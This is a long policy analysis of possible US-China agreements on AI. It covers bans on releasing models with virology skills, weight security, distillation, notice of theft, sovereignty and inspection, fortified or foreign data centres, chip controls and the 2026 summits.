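No level of security protects a model that its developer publishes. Hendrycks and colleagues consider public release a potentially greater threat than theft by a superpower, because it would give the model to terrorists, who are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. They propose a ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills, and they single out virology because pathogens can reproduce and spread beyond anyone's control. Their precedent is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons.

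Under the ban, developers could still build these models and sell supervised access to them. Under the paper's wider proposals, a virologist who proved her identity could use abilities that are unavailable to anonymous customers. The developer could also cut off a customer who misused the model, which is impossible once the customer has the weights.

"Expert-level" is hard to define. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems that Hendrycks helped to write, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. By that measure, AI reached expert level more than a year before the end of 2026. But a model that can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to guide an untrained person through it, so a ban based on the written test might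 cover many models that add little to the danger.

A release test would also have to examine the model a terrorist could make from the published weights, not only the one the developer offers. OpenAI tried this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable in biology as they could make it, and concluded that it stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk. But cheap new techniques can later make a public model more capable than the tested version, so the threshold would need a safety margin.

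**How long a ban has to hold.** Current practice is far from a ban. DeepSeek published R1's weights, OpenAI followed with gpt-oss, and leading Chinese models were still open-weight in late 2026. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that Chinese AI trailed American AI by about six months in 2025. Because several of the best Chinese developers publish their weights, that estimate is a rough guide to how far open models lag behind closed ones. However, it compares countries rather than open and closed models, and the gap may differ in virology.

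How much protection closed weights provide depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. RAND observes that nobody gains from guarding copies of a model that is publicly available. Guarding a closed model achieves almost as little if another developer has published one that is equally good at the dangerous task. If the lag is six months and there is no ban, a laboratory that spent heavily on SL3 security would keep a given ability from terrorists for about half a year. The minimum security that Hendrycks and colleagues want is therefore worth much less without the red line.

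The red line in turn depends on security. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. A ban on publication would not have prevented either leak, because the developer had not chosen to make that copy public.

Enforcement would also become harder over time. If the compute required kept halving every eight months, a training run that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days would need about 4,000 two years later. Many more developers could then produce a model above the threshold. A ban that begins with a handful of companies in two countries would soon have to cover companies in many, and a single release anywhere would defeat it.

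### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn from that too. The stronger model's weights never leave the data centre. The resulting imitation may be good at the tasks the questions covered and poor at others.

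Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so distillation is not in itself theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the innovations that helped DeepSeek compete with American companies using much less computing power. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's low costs also had other causes, and the costs were less remarkable than they first appeared. The $5.6 million it reported for one training run excluded earlier research, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

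An imitator could generate a million answers of a thousand tokens each, or a billion tokens in total, for about $5,000 at the rate RAND cited in 2024. Commercial prices are higher and newer models may write much longer answers, but the cost would still be tiny compared with that of training a leading model.

RAND lists distillation as a method of attack and suggests defences such as limiting the number of questions per account and watching for suspicious patterns. An imitator can respond by opening many accounts. A developer cannot prevent distillation entirely without refusing to sell its product, and the experts RAND consulted were very unsure how well defences against AI-specific attacks would work.

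Distillation is less effective at spreading an ability when the stronger model's filters block its use. If the filters block answers about making pathogens more dangerous, an imitator cannot collect those answers, although its model may still gain general skill in biology. Filters can therefore support the red line on virology, but they cannot protect a general lead over China in the same way.

The surest defence against distillation is to keep the best model for internal use. This also prevents customers, independent testers and foreign governments from using the model, which can teach them a good deal about it. A developer that withheld its models would therefore give a rival one more reason to suspect a hidden project.

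### What an agreement could say

A workable agreement between the United States and China would leave out distillation and most training methods, because neither state could easily stop these from spreading and each would want to learn the other's methods. It could still include three obligations.

Under a minimum-security agreement, each state would require RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) for any model above an agreed level of danger, with SL4 as a later goal to stop smaller states from stealing the weights. The requirement should cover every such model a state holds, including stolen ones, since terrorists could take a stolen model from the state that stole it or from the original holder. The agreement would need its own list of requirements, because RAND describes its measures as benchmarks, not a complete standard. Governments could help developers comply by vetting staff and sharing intelligence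 on hackers, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. A separate problem is how outsiders could check that weights are protected without learning how to steal them.

The agreement might also need to discourage too much secrecy. A promise to stay below SL5 would resemble the limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but few governments would sign an agreement that required them to leave secrets where a rival could steal them. A more acceptable rule would let a state protect weights as strongly as it liked, as long as it declared the project and the data centres it used.

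**Notice of theft.** If terrorists or a third state stole a dangerous model, the victim would tell the other power within a few days what the model could do and who might have it. The recipient could then repair vulnerable software or warn companies that make DNA to order. States already report thefts of nuclear material similarly, through the International Atomic Energy Agency's incident database. Early warning could also prevent a dangerous mistake if hackers used a stolen American model to attack China, because Beijing would be less likely to blame Washington if it already knew of the theft.

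Copying weights removes nothing from an inventory, however, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, so notices would often come late or never. Companies would be reluctant to admit a breach, and a government would not want to reveal how it had learned of one. The duty to notify would make little sense when the suspected thief was the other party to the agreement, so it should cover only thefts by third parties. The parties should also specify whether unauthorised use counts, because the Mythos Preview incident would otherwise fall outside the duty.

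Under a release threshold, both states would forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a set level of ability in virology. The states would have to use the same tests, run them before release on versions without safeguards, and revise them as techniques improved.

| Test | Minimum security | Notice of theft | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Strong help against terrorists, and against smaller states at SL4 | Some help in containing a stolen model | Strong help for as long as every able developer obeys |
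| Visible projects | Harmful at high levels unless states declare their projects | Little effect | Shows the abilities of models meant for release, not of secret ones |
| Openness to interruption | Makes secret tampering harder, leaves power and cooling exposed | No effect | No effect on closed projects |
| No sudden dash | Stops a thief from skipping years of training | Warns that somebody may have done so | Of little use, since virology skill is not what a dash requires |
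| Clear red lines | Hard to observe from outside | Helps to tell a theft from a state's own act | Clear if both sides accept the same tests |

The release threshold would help most against terrorism and least with deterrence between the two powers, because a model too weak in virology to trigger the ban could still be a good base for automated AI research. A threshold based on the ability to automate AI research would address deterrence more directly. It would also stop developers from publishing models that are dangerous mainly because they are generally capable, including those that Chinese companies have the most commercial reason to release.

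## Sovereignty, spying and permitted inspection

American and European officials usually use "information security" to mean protecting computers, networks and secrets, and the proposals for guarding model weights use it the same way. Russian and Chinese diplomats also apply the term to what people read and write online, because they regard some content as a threat to the state. Their agreements rest on information sovereignty, a state's claim to govern data, networks and content in its territory without outside interference. MAIM depends on such interference, so an agreement of this kind could forbid the conduct that is supposed to deter a race.

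### The wider meaning of information security

Russia first raised information security at the United Nations in 1998. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) says that officers of FAPSI, then Russia's electronic intelligence agency, largely shaped the country's approach. Their ideas made little headway at the UN but took hold in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security group that Russia, China and four Central Asian states founded in 2001.

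The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, signed in 2009, lists six main threats. Most governments would recognise several of them, such as cybercrime and terrorism, but another is the spread of information that harms the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" of other states. An annex gives the example of content that distorts the picture of a country's political system.

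The SCO list also includes using a dominant position in information technology to harm other states. The annex describes advanced countries that deliberately hinder others' access to technology, or hide monitoring functions in the equipment they sell. By this definition, American chip controls are a threat to information security, and so is an exported chip that secretly reports its location. If American negotiators proposed talks on information security to address the theft of model weights, they should expect China to bring up export controls.

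China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed similar ideas to the UN General Assembly in September 2011 as a voluntary code of conduct. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the draft as *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011). States that accepted it would promise not to use networks for hostile activities and to help curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic and social stability. The draft protected the freedom to seek and share information only "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws".

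In January 2015 the same four states, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised code. They replaced the earlier draft's deference to national law with a reference to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. McKune considers this a smaller concession than it looks, because the code quotes mainly the covenant's permitted restrictions on free expression. The sponsors also added a pledge not to use networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs in order to undermine their stability. Neither draft mentions espionage, and the General Assembly did not adopt either one.

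Russia and China went further in a bilateral agreement on 8 May 2015. Article 4 gives each side the right to protect its information resources from "misuse and unsanctioned interference, including computer attacks", and both promise not to do such things to each other. Some observers called this a non-aggression pact for cyberspace. Korzak (2015), in *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?*, thought the label overstated because each government could interpret "misuse" and "unsanctioned interference" in its own way.

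The wider meaning causes a particular problem for AI models because they produce content. A ban on spreading harmful information could cover an open-weight model's answers about Chinese politics as well as its answers about pathogens. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a ban, so an agreement on dangerous models would have to name the weights and abilities it covered and exclude political content.

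### What the UN norms protect

Government experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under one of these norms, a state should not violate its obligations under international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its use in providing services to the public.

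This norm restricts some steps on MAIM's escalation ladder more than others. A cyberattack on a power station would probably violate it, because hospitals and homes may depend on the same electricity. Secret tampering with a training run might not, because nobody is using an unfinished model. This distinction would be harder to draw at a data centre that both trains new models and runs existing ones for millions of users.

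The experts also recommended that governments tell one another which categories of infrastructure they regard as critical. A state could list its AI data centres and then call any interference with them a breach of an accepted norm. The other side could reply that a project to dominate the world is not a public service. The report provides no procedure for deciding who is right, and the norms do not mention spying.

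### The contradiction

MAIM requires a state to observe AI projects in a rival's territory without permission and to be ready to damage them. China rejected both in *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, a paper it issued in December 2021. According to the paper, no state may access another's infrastructure without permission, and none may engage in "ICT-enabled espionage or damages" against others, where ICT means information and communications technology. China regards this rule as binding international law, whereas the UN norms are voluntary.

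Apart from the legal contradiction, an unconditional promise of non-interference weakens deterrence to the extent that the other side trusts it. If the United States and China both promised never to enter each other's AI systems, China's promise would reassure Washington only by removing its fear that China would sabotage an American project, and deterrence depends on that fear.

States often sign such promises and go on spying. McKune notes that China has cited the code of conduct as evidence of its good faith when accused of espionage. A government can continue a covert programme that contradicts its public position, but after denouncing all cyber interference it cannot easily publish an escalation ladder that begins with such interference. Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Press release on the SCO member states' initiative*, contrasted the 2015 code with proposals to regulate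 cyber warfare. An agreed ladder of sabotage would be a proposal of that kind.

Spying and sabotage need separate solutions. States could agree to permit observation but forbid sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on what a rival might do if the agreement broke down. They could also make the ban on sabotage conditional. International law lets a state respond to another's breach by suspending some of its own obligations, if the response is proportionate and does not involve force. If a treaty banned a particular kind of AI project, a state that used a cyberattack to stop one would have a legal argument it lacks today, though lawyers would still disagree about when a cyberattack amounts to force.

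### Leaving spying unmentioned

The simplest way to avoid the contradiction is to leave security espionage out of the agreement. The United States and China did this on 25 September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. *Suspect and Victim* (2015) describes how the United States had previously insisted on separating economic espionage from intelligence gathering for security, while China had called all cyber espionage unacceptable. The understanding followed the American distinction without requiring China to endorse spying.

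Early evidence on compliance was encouraging. The Jackson School of International Studies' *China-Russia Cybersecurity Cooperation* reported that Chinese espionage against the United States had declined since the deal. American and Chinese officials also followed up through a working group on cyber issues, which had met twice by the time CFR published *Despite Cyber Agreements, Russia and China Are Not as Close*. Follow-up between Russia and China, it noted, was much slower.

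But the decline may have had other causes. The security company FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. Washington had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising his armed forces. American officials also said the improvement did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with stealing from companies for China's intelligence service, and officials accused Beijing of breaking its commitment, which Beijing denied. The understanding may have reduced commercial theft for a few years, but it had no inspectors who could establish whether it did.

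The Russia-China agreement, with its much broader promise, seems to have done worse. The Jackson School reported that, according to Costin Raiu of the Russian security company Kaspersky, attacks by "Chinese-speaking" groups on Russian targets rose 300 per cent between December 2015 and February 2016. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three months and a group's language does not prove that a government directed it, but it gives no support to the idea that banning more kinds of spying reduces spying.

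Applied to AI, the 2015 distinction would let a Chinese intelligence officer find out how close an American laboratory was to superintelligence, but not pass its training methods to a Chinese company. That would preserve much of the early warning MAIM depends on while protecting the developer's investment. The distinction is hard to maintain, though, because private companies build the models that matter most for security, and an officer who copied a training method to assess the danger would already have the information a competitor wanted.

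Silence also does nothing to prevent misunderstandings when a state discovers a spy. The access an intruder needs to read a project's files may also be enough to corrupt them, so a state that finds foreign software in its training cluster may assume an attack is about to begin.

### Permitting observation and banning concealment

The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) dealt openly with observation and set limits that satellites could help to check. The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep missile defences in two areas, with no more than 100 launchers in each, and in 1974 they cut the number of areas to one. Neither could defend its whole territory or deploy the systems abroad.

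Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side would check the other's compliance using its national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment that impeded this checking. Garwin and Sagdeev, in *Verification of Compliance with the ABM Treaty*, credit the treaty with setting the precedent of explicitly accepting such observation. The superpowers repeated these clauses in their 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces.

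However, neither superpower had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". This exception made it harder to tell concealment from ordinary building work. In the 1970s the United States put large shelters over its Minuteman missile silos to protect the workers modernising them from the weather. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters hid the silos. The two sides discussed the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had set up for such questions, and in 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by about half.

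A later dispute took much longer to resolve. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials claimed that it would track spacecraft, which the treaty permitted, and conceded the violation only in 1989. The images showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, but the exception depended on the radar's purpose, so the two sides could keep arguing about whether it was allowed.

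The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members, who eventually numbered more than 30, fly unarmed observation aircraft over any part of one another's territory with about three days' notice. The host's officials could travel on board, and other members could obtain the photographs. The treaty limited how sharp those photographs could be. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left the following year. China never joined, so it would be accepting such flights for the first time.

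An AI agreement could fairly easily copy the protection for satellites and flights, but extending it to hacking would be much harder. Satellites observe from outside, so a state loses little by not interfering with them. If foreign hackers counted as national technical means, a promise not to interfere with them would require a developer to leave known security flaws unfixed, and terrorists could use the same flaws to steal the model weights. Permitted observation would therefore have to stay outside the network, where it can reveal buildings, power lines and cooling equipment but not what the chips are doing.

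Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the ABM Treaty as a case in which states relied on their own intelligence. The treaty was easier to check because it limited large, fixed objects, and it needed only two parties. A rule against fortified data centres would share both advantages, unlike a rule against training a particular kind of model.

The treaty's withdrawal clause would need revision too. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and the United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Six months was short compared with the time needed to build a national missile defence, but a developer with 32,000 advanced chips could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. An AI agreement would need longer notice, or inspections that continued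 until a state had left.

### Inspection by consent

China's 2021 paper prohibits access "without permission", so inspection by consent would be compatible with its view of sovereignty. The paper also treats cooperation between states as a principle. The SCO members' 2009 agreement offers no similar basis for inspection. It does not require any member to disclose information that might harm its national interests, and it rules out exchanging state secrets without a further agreement. A state that wanted inspections would have to negotiate them separately.

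A state may withhold consent when inspection matters most. The usual remedy is to consent in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, partly for fear of the political consequences and of similar demands in return. An AI agreement might do better with a fixed number of visits a year, so that a request would not amount to an accusation.

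Inspection may also help an attacker. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses to the other side. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is harmless may also learn where its cooling pumps are. MAIM's supporters might welcome this because it keeps projects vulnerable to disruption, but the state under inspection would not. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only a few agreed facts, if the technology for checking a project without exposing its secrets proves reliable.

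Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspection, which is an awkward basis for a treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. A threat to bomb a data centre would count as force, though a threat to corrupt a training run may not. A reciprocal bargain would be legally safer and easier to defend at home.

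Such a bargain could also reduce the conflict over sabotage by making immunity conditional. Each side would promise not to interfere with any project that the other had declared and opened to inspection. Secret projects would still face the threat of sabotage, but China could still present the agreement as respect for sovereignty. The joint off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would go further, because both states would consent to a shutdown in advance. Beijing would find it hard to reconcile conditional immunity with the 2021 paper, which makes no exception for undeclared projects.

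### A training cluster moves underground

Suppose state A moves 32,000 advanced chips into a tunnel under a mountain and tells state B that this is ordinary protection against terrorists and missiles. The explanation is plausible, since the chips are very valuable and Mazarr recommends fortification to the United States for defensive reasons. But the cluster could also complete a leading training run in about 90 days, safe from most of B's weapons.

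B would probably know that the site existed. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the tunnel draws about 45 megawatts, nearly all of which has to leave the mountain as heat. B's satellites could detect the excavated rock, the power lines and the cooling equipment, but not whether the chips were training a model or running a payment system.

What B could demand depends on the agreement between them.

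| Kind of agreement | What B could demand | How A could lawfully respond |
|---|---|---|
| SCO or Russia-China agreement | Consultations | Withhold state secrets and treat any intrusion as a breach |
| UN norms | Nothing binding, though B could ask for talks | List the tunnel as critical infrastructure |
| Understanding on commercial theft | Nothing about the tunnel | Keep B's spies out as well as it can |
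| Ban on fortification and concealment, like the ABM Treaty | An explanation, removal of covers, and dismantling if the tunnel breaks a limit | Argue that the tunnel follows existing building practice |
| Observation flights, like Open Skies | A flight over the site within days | Keep everyone out of the tunnel |
| Inspection with advance consent | Entry within a fixed time and evidence of what the chips do | Shield unrelated secrets, but not refuse entry |

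The first three would leave B dependent on espionage, and A could isolate the cluster from outside networks without breaking any promise. B might then have to choose between trusting A's explanation and attacking a site whose purpose it did not know. Observation flights would improve B's estimate of the tunnel's size but would not establish what the site was for.

A ban on fortification would let B object without proving what A intended. To avoid another dispute like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the two states would have to define a fortified site by physical features, such as the depth of rock above it, and allow no exception for ordinary protection. They would also have to drop the exception for current building practices, or a state that already had underground data centres could keep adding to them.

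Each state might insist on keeping a few military computers underground. The ABM Treaty banned a national missile defence but permitted a small one. An AI agreement could similarly allow each state one fortified site with up to 1,000 advanced chips, far too few for a leading training run. Satellites could not count chips underground, so even this rule would require some inspection.

The best time for B to demand entry would be before the chips arrived. Building an underground site is slow, so the two governments would have several years to argue about access. An empty tunnel contains no model weights to steal, so A would have little reason to refuse a visit except to hide its plans. Once training had begun, A would have better reasons to keep inspectors out, and B would have less time to argue for entry.

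### Data centres in a third country

A state could also put a project abroad, where a data centre's owner, host and user may belong to different countries. For example, an American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer. Under China's paper, Malaysia has jurisdiction over the infrastructure and data in its territory. Under the same paper, a state may claim "necessary and reasonable" jurisdiction over activities abroad that have a genuine and substantial connection to it, and China could apply this to the developer. The United States has a claim through its export rules and the American owner.

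No single government could authorize a full inspection of this site. Malaysia could admit inspectors to the building, and the owner could show them the chips and power records. But the Chinese developer would control the code and data that revealed what the chips were doing, and the Chinese government might forbid the developer to share them. Inspections under a treaty between the United States and China would therefore require both Malaysia's agreement and contracts that obliged owners and users to cooperate.

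Sabotage would be even more complicated. If the United States believed that the Chinese project had crossed a red line, it could order the American owner to switch off the machines, without hacking anyone. To stop an American project in Malaysia, China would have to ask the Malaysian government for help or attack the site. An attack would violate Malaysia's sovereignty, even though Malaysia had threatened nobody, and might disrupt other customers at the site. Renting abroad leaves the user more exposed to the owner's government than to other rivals.

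A rival could first put pressure on the host country. Under the UN norms, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. Training a powerful model is not currently such an act, so Malaysia could reject a complaint. China's paper has a broader rule that states must not knowingly let their territory be used for activities that undermine other states' "national security or interests". Under that wording, China could ask Malaysia to close an American project, and the United States could ask the same about a Chinese one. Malaysia would then have to judge which foreign AI projects were dangerous.

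The two powers could avoid the problem by copying the ABM Treaty's ban on deployment abroad. Each would keep its largest training runs at home, where one government has authority over the site, and use foreign data centres only for smaller jobs and for running finished models. This would make inspection much simpler. It would also take business from countries that have built data centres to attract leading developers. Chinese companies that depend on rented American chips would lose the most.

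## Who would have to accept the agreements

One party's refusal to join defeats an agreement if nobody else can supply what that party withholds. Only the United States and China would need to accept a ban on fortified data centres. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights could be defeated by one company in a third country. Shared chip controls depend on several governments and firms, some of which matter much more than others.

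### Suppliers, host states and Russia

Every seller of finished chips has to join, because a third party that wants to buy them needs only one willing seller. Making chips, however, requires many suppliers at once. An advanced factory depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits onto silicon, as well as Japanese chemicals and equipment and American tools. Any of the three countries could hold the factory back by refusing to sell.

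Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the rules, independently of the others. If five suppliers can sell finished chips, the chance that at least one breaks the rules is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). If a factory needs forbidden goods from all three countries, the chance that all three sell them is one in 8,000 (0.05³). The second figure is too low in practice, because one quarrel with Washington could lead several governments to relax their controls together. Even so, the two powers could tolerate a hesitant Netherlands or Japan better than a hesitant seller of finished chips.

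South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If South Korea refused to join the controls, a terrorist group would gain little, because memory is of no use without a processor. Huawei would gain more, because it designs processors and needs memory for them. South Korea's acceptance therefore matters more to American controls on China than to controls that China would join.

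Taiwan is harder to include, because Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and would not sign a treaty that listed it as a state. At their November meeting Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support "Taiwan independence", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The nuclear regime offers a precedent, because the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. American export rules already apply to Taiwanese chips made with American technology, so Washington could require the factories to report each advanced chip they make, though Beijing would then have to trust records that came through Washington.

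Host states such as Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have less power over new chips, which suppliers can withhold, than over chips already in their data centres. They would want a guaranteed supply of new chips in return for admitting inspectors. American policy may be moving away from such a guarantee. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, inspectors would have fewer foreign sites to visit, but the host states would have more reason to buy Chinese chips and little reason to cooperate with Washington.

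Russia makes no advanced AI chips, so its refusal would not open a new source of them, but chips could still be smuggled through Russia. It could also attack a project that the United States and China had promised each other to leave alone, and the victim might blame the wrong country. Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement are a reason not to give it a vote on the control list. A separate Russian promise not to attack declared projects would avoid the risk of more vetoes. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen in November, but WGCU reports only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

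Governments can compel the companies in their territory, so they do not strictly need a chip maker's consent. But a register would depend on records that companies keep, and an unwilling company can keep them badly.

| Party | What it would have to do | What it could gain | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Share chip records, open leading projects to inspection | A view of Chinese projects, fewer capable third parties | Ends any joint agreement |
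| China | Do the same, and restrain its open-weight developers | A view of American projects, steadier access to chips | Leaves only an American-led scheme |
| Taiwan | Make its factories report advanced chips | More secure trade | Leaves gaps in the register that American rules could partly fill |
| Netherlands and Japan | Withhold chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement | Perhaps more sales to China | Helps outsiders to build factories over several years |
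| South Korea | Control high-bandwidth memory | Perhaps more sales to China | Helps states that have their own processors |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Gulf states | Admit inspectors, identify large tenants | A guaranteed chip supply | Protects secrecy at existing sites, but suppliers can stop new chips |
| Russia | Stop smuggling, leave declared projects alone | The same immunity for its own projects | Leaves a smuggling route and another possible saboteur |
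| Chip makers and cloud firms | Keep records of buyers and large users | One set of rules in both markets | Makes the register unreliable |
| Model developers | Secure dangerous weights, test models before release | Protection from theft, and rivals under the same rules | Lets a single release defeat a ban |

### What the two powers agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. None of the commitments they announced would limit chips, protect model weights or allow inspections.

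At their May meeting in Beijing, the US and Chinese leaders created a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, that phrase appears to leave semiconductors, AI and export controls out of the bargaining. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods and rare earths but does not mention AI. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

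China was the first to announce a result on AI from the Trump-Xi summit. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States had made no similar announcement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies published its review of the summit, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

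In Washington in September, the White House confirmed a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It promised the next exchange by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

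In early November, American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If either power blamed the other for damage to a training run, this group's work might be as useful as the AI channel.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not describe them or say when officials would negotiate them. The more specific phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weaker source than the official accounts. China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, according to The Straits Times'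 *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Treasury Secretary Bessent also told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human control of military AI, though VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the commitment in two ways. He first said that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second, narrower version might not cover a secret cyberattack on a data centre. The first would at least require a person to approve the attack, which would reduce the risk of an automated response to a false alarm. Neither version restricts AI development.

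Whether the two governments have held the dialogue depends on whether AI discussions within other meetings count. Officials discussed AI in the trade consultations before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders did discuss AI there. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since September.

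Bessent had set out a modest agenda for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would be a first step towards a release threshold for dangerous models, though exchanging methods would not commit anyone to withholding a model that fails. The two governments could also agree to use the incident channel to report stolen weights.

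The Group of 20 (G20), a forum of major economies, had added nothing by early December because its Miami summit is on December 14 and 15. Trump says Xi plans to attend (aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). The American plan for the summit leaves little room for a wider agreement. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, that a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

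### Would China accept, and would it comply?

The shared danger from terrorists is the best argument for China accepting the agreements. Chinese officials also speak of shared responsibility. Guo said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on governance, and in Shenzhen Xi called for coordination against safety risks so that AI always remains under human control. After the May summit, a Fudan University analysis (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

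None of these statements includes an offer of a chip count or a data-centre visit. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had raised the question of whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. Two summits later, the written results were still mainly procedural.

The main Chinese objection is that American controls serve to contain China. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. His comment followed the November rule on remote access to chips, which the United States released three days before the leaders met. China would therefore probably join shared controls only if the United States eased some of the controls aimed at China.

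Beijing may also value talks for reasons unrelated to AI safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's language about "strategic stability" as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, China gains from a dialogue whether or not it leads to inspections. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, warned against "excessive illusions" that summits would change the relationship.

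Dodge and Hochberg claim that Beijing would cheat on a joint agreement. Commercial hacking after the 2015 understanding gives this claim some support. So does a 2026 White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). CSIS reports that Chinese state hackers have also infiltrated American energy, water and communications networks. Those intrusions are evidence of preparation for sabotage, but most of this activity is not evidence of broken agreements, because China has not promised the United States a general end to spying.

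Nuclear exports are a closer test because China has accepted shared controls on them. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. China argued that an earlier contract exempted the sales, but other members disputed this. The United States persuaded the group to exempt India in 2008. Both powers bent the rules to help a partner but left the regime in place. They would probably seek similar exceptions to chip controls, China for Pakistan or Russia and the United States for its partners in the Gulf.

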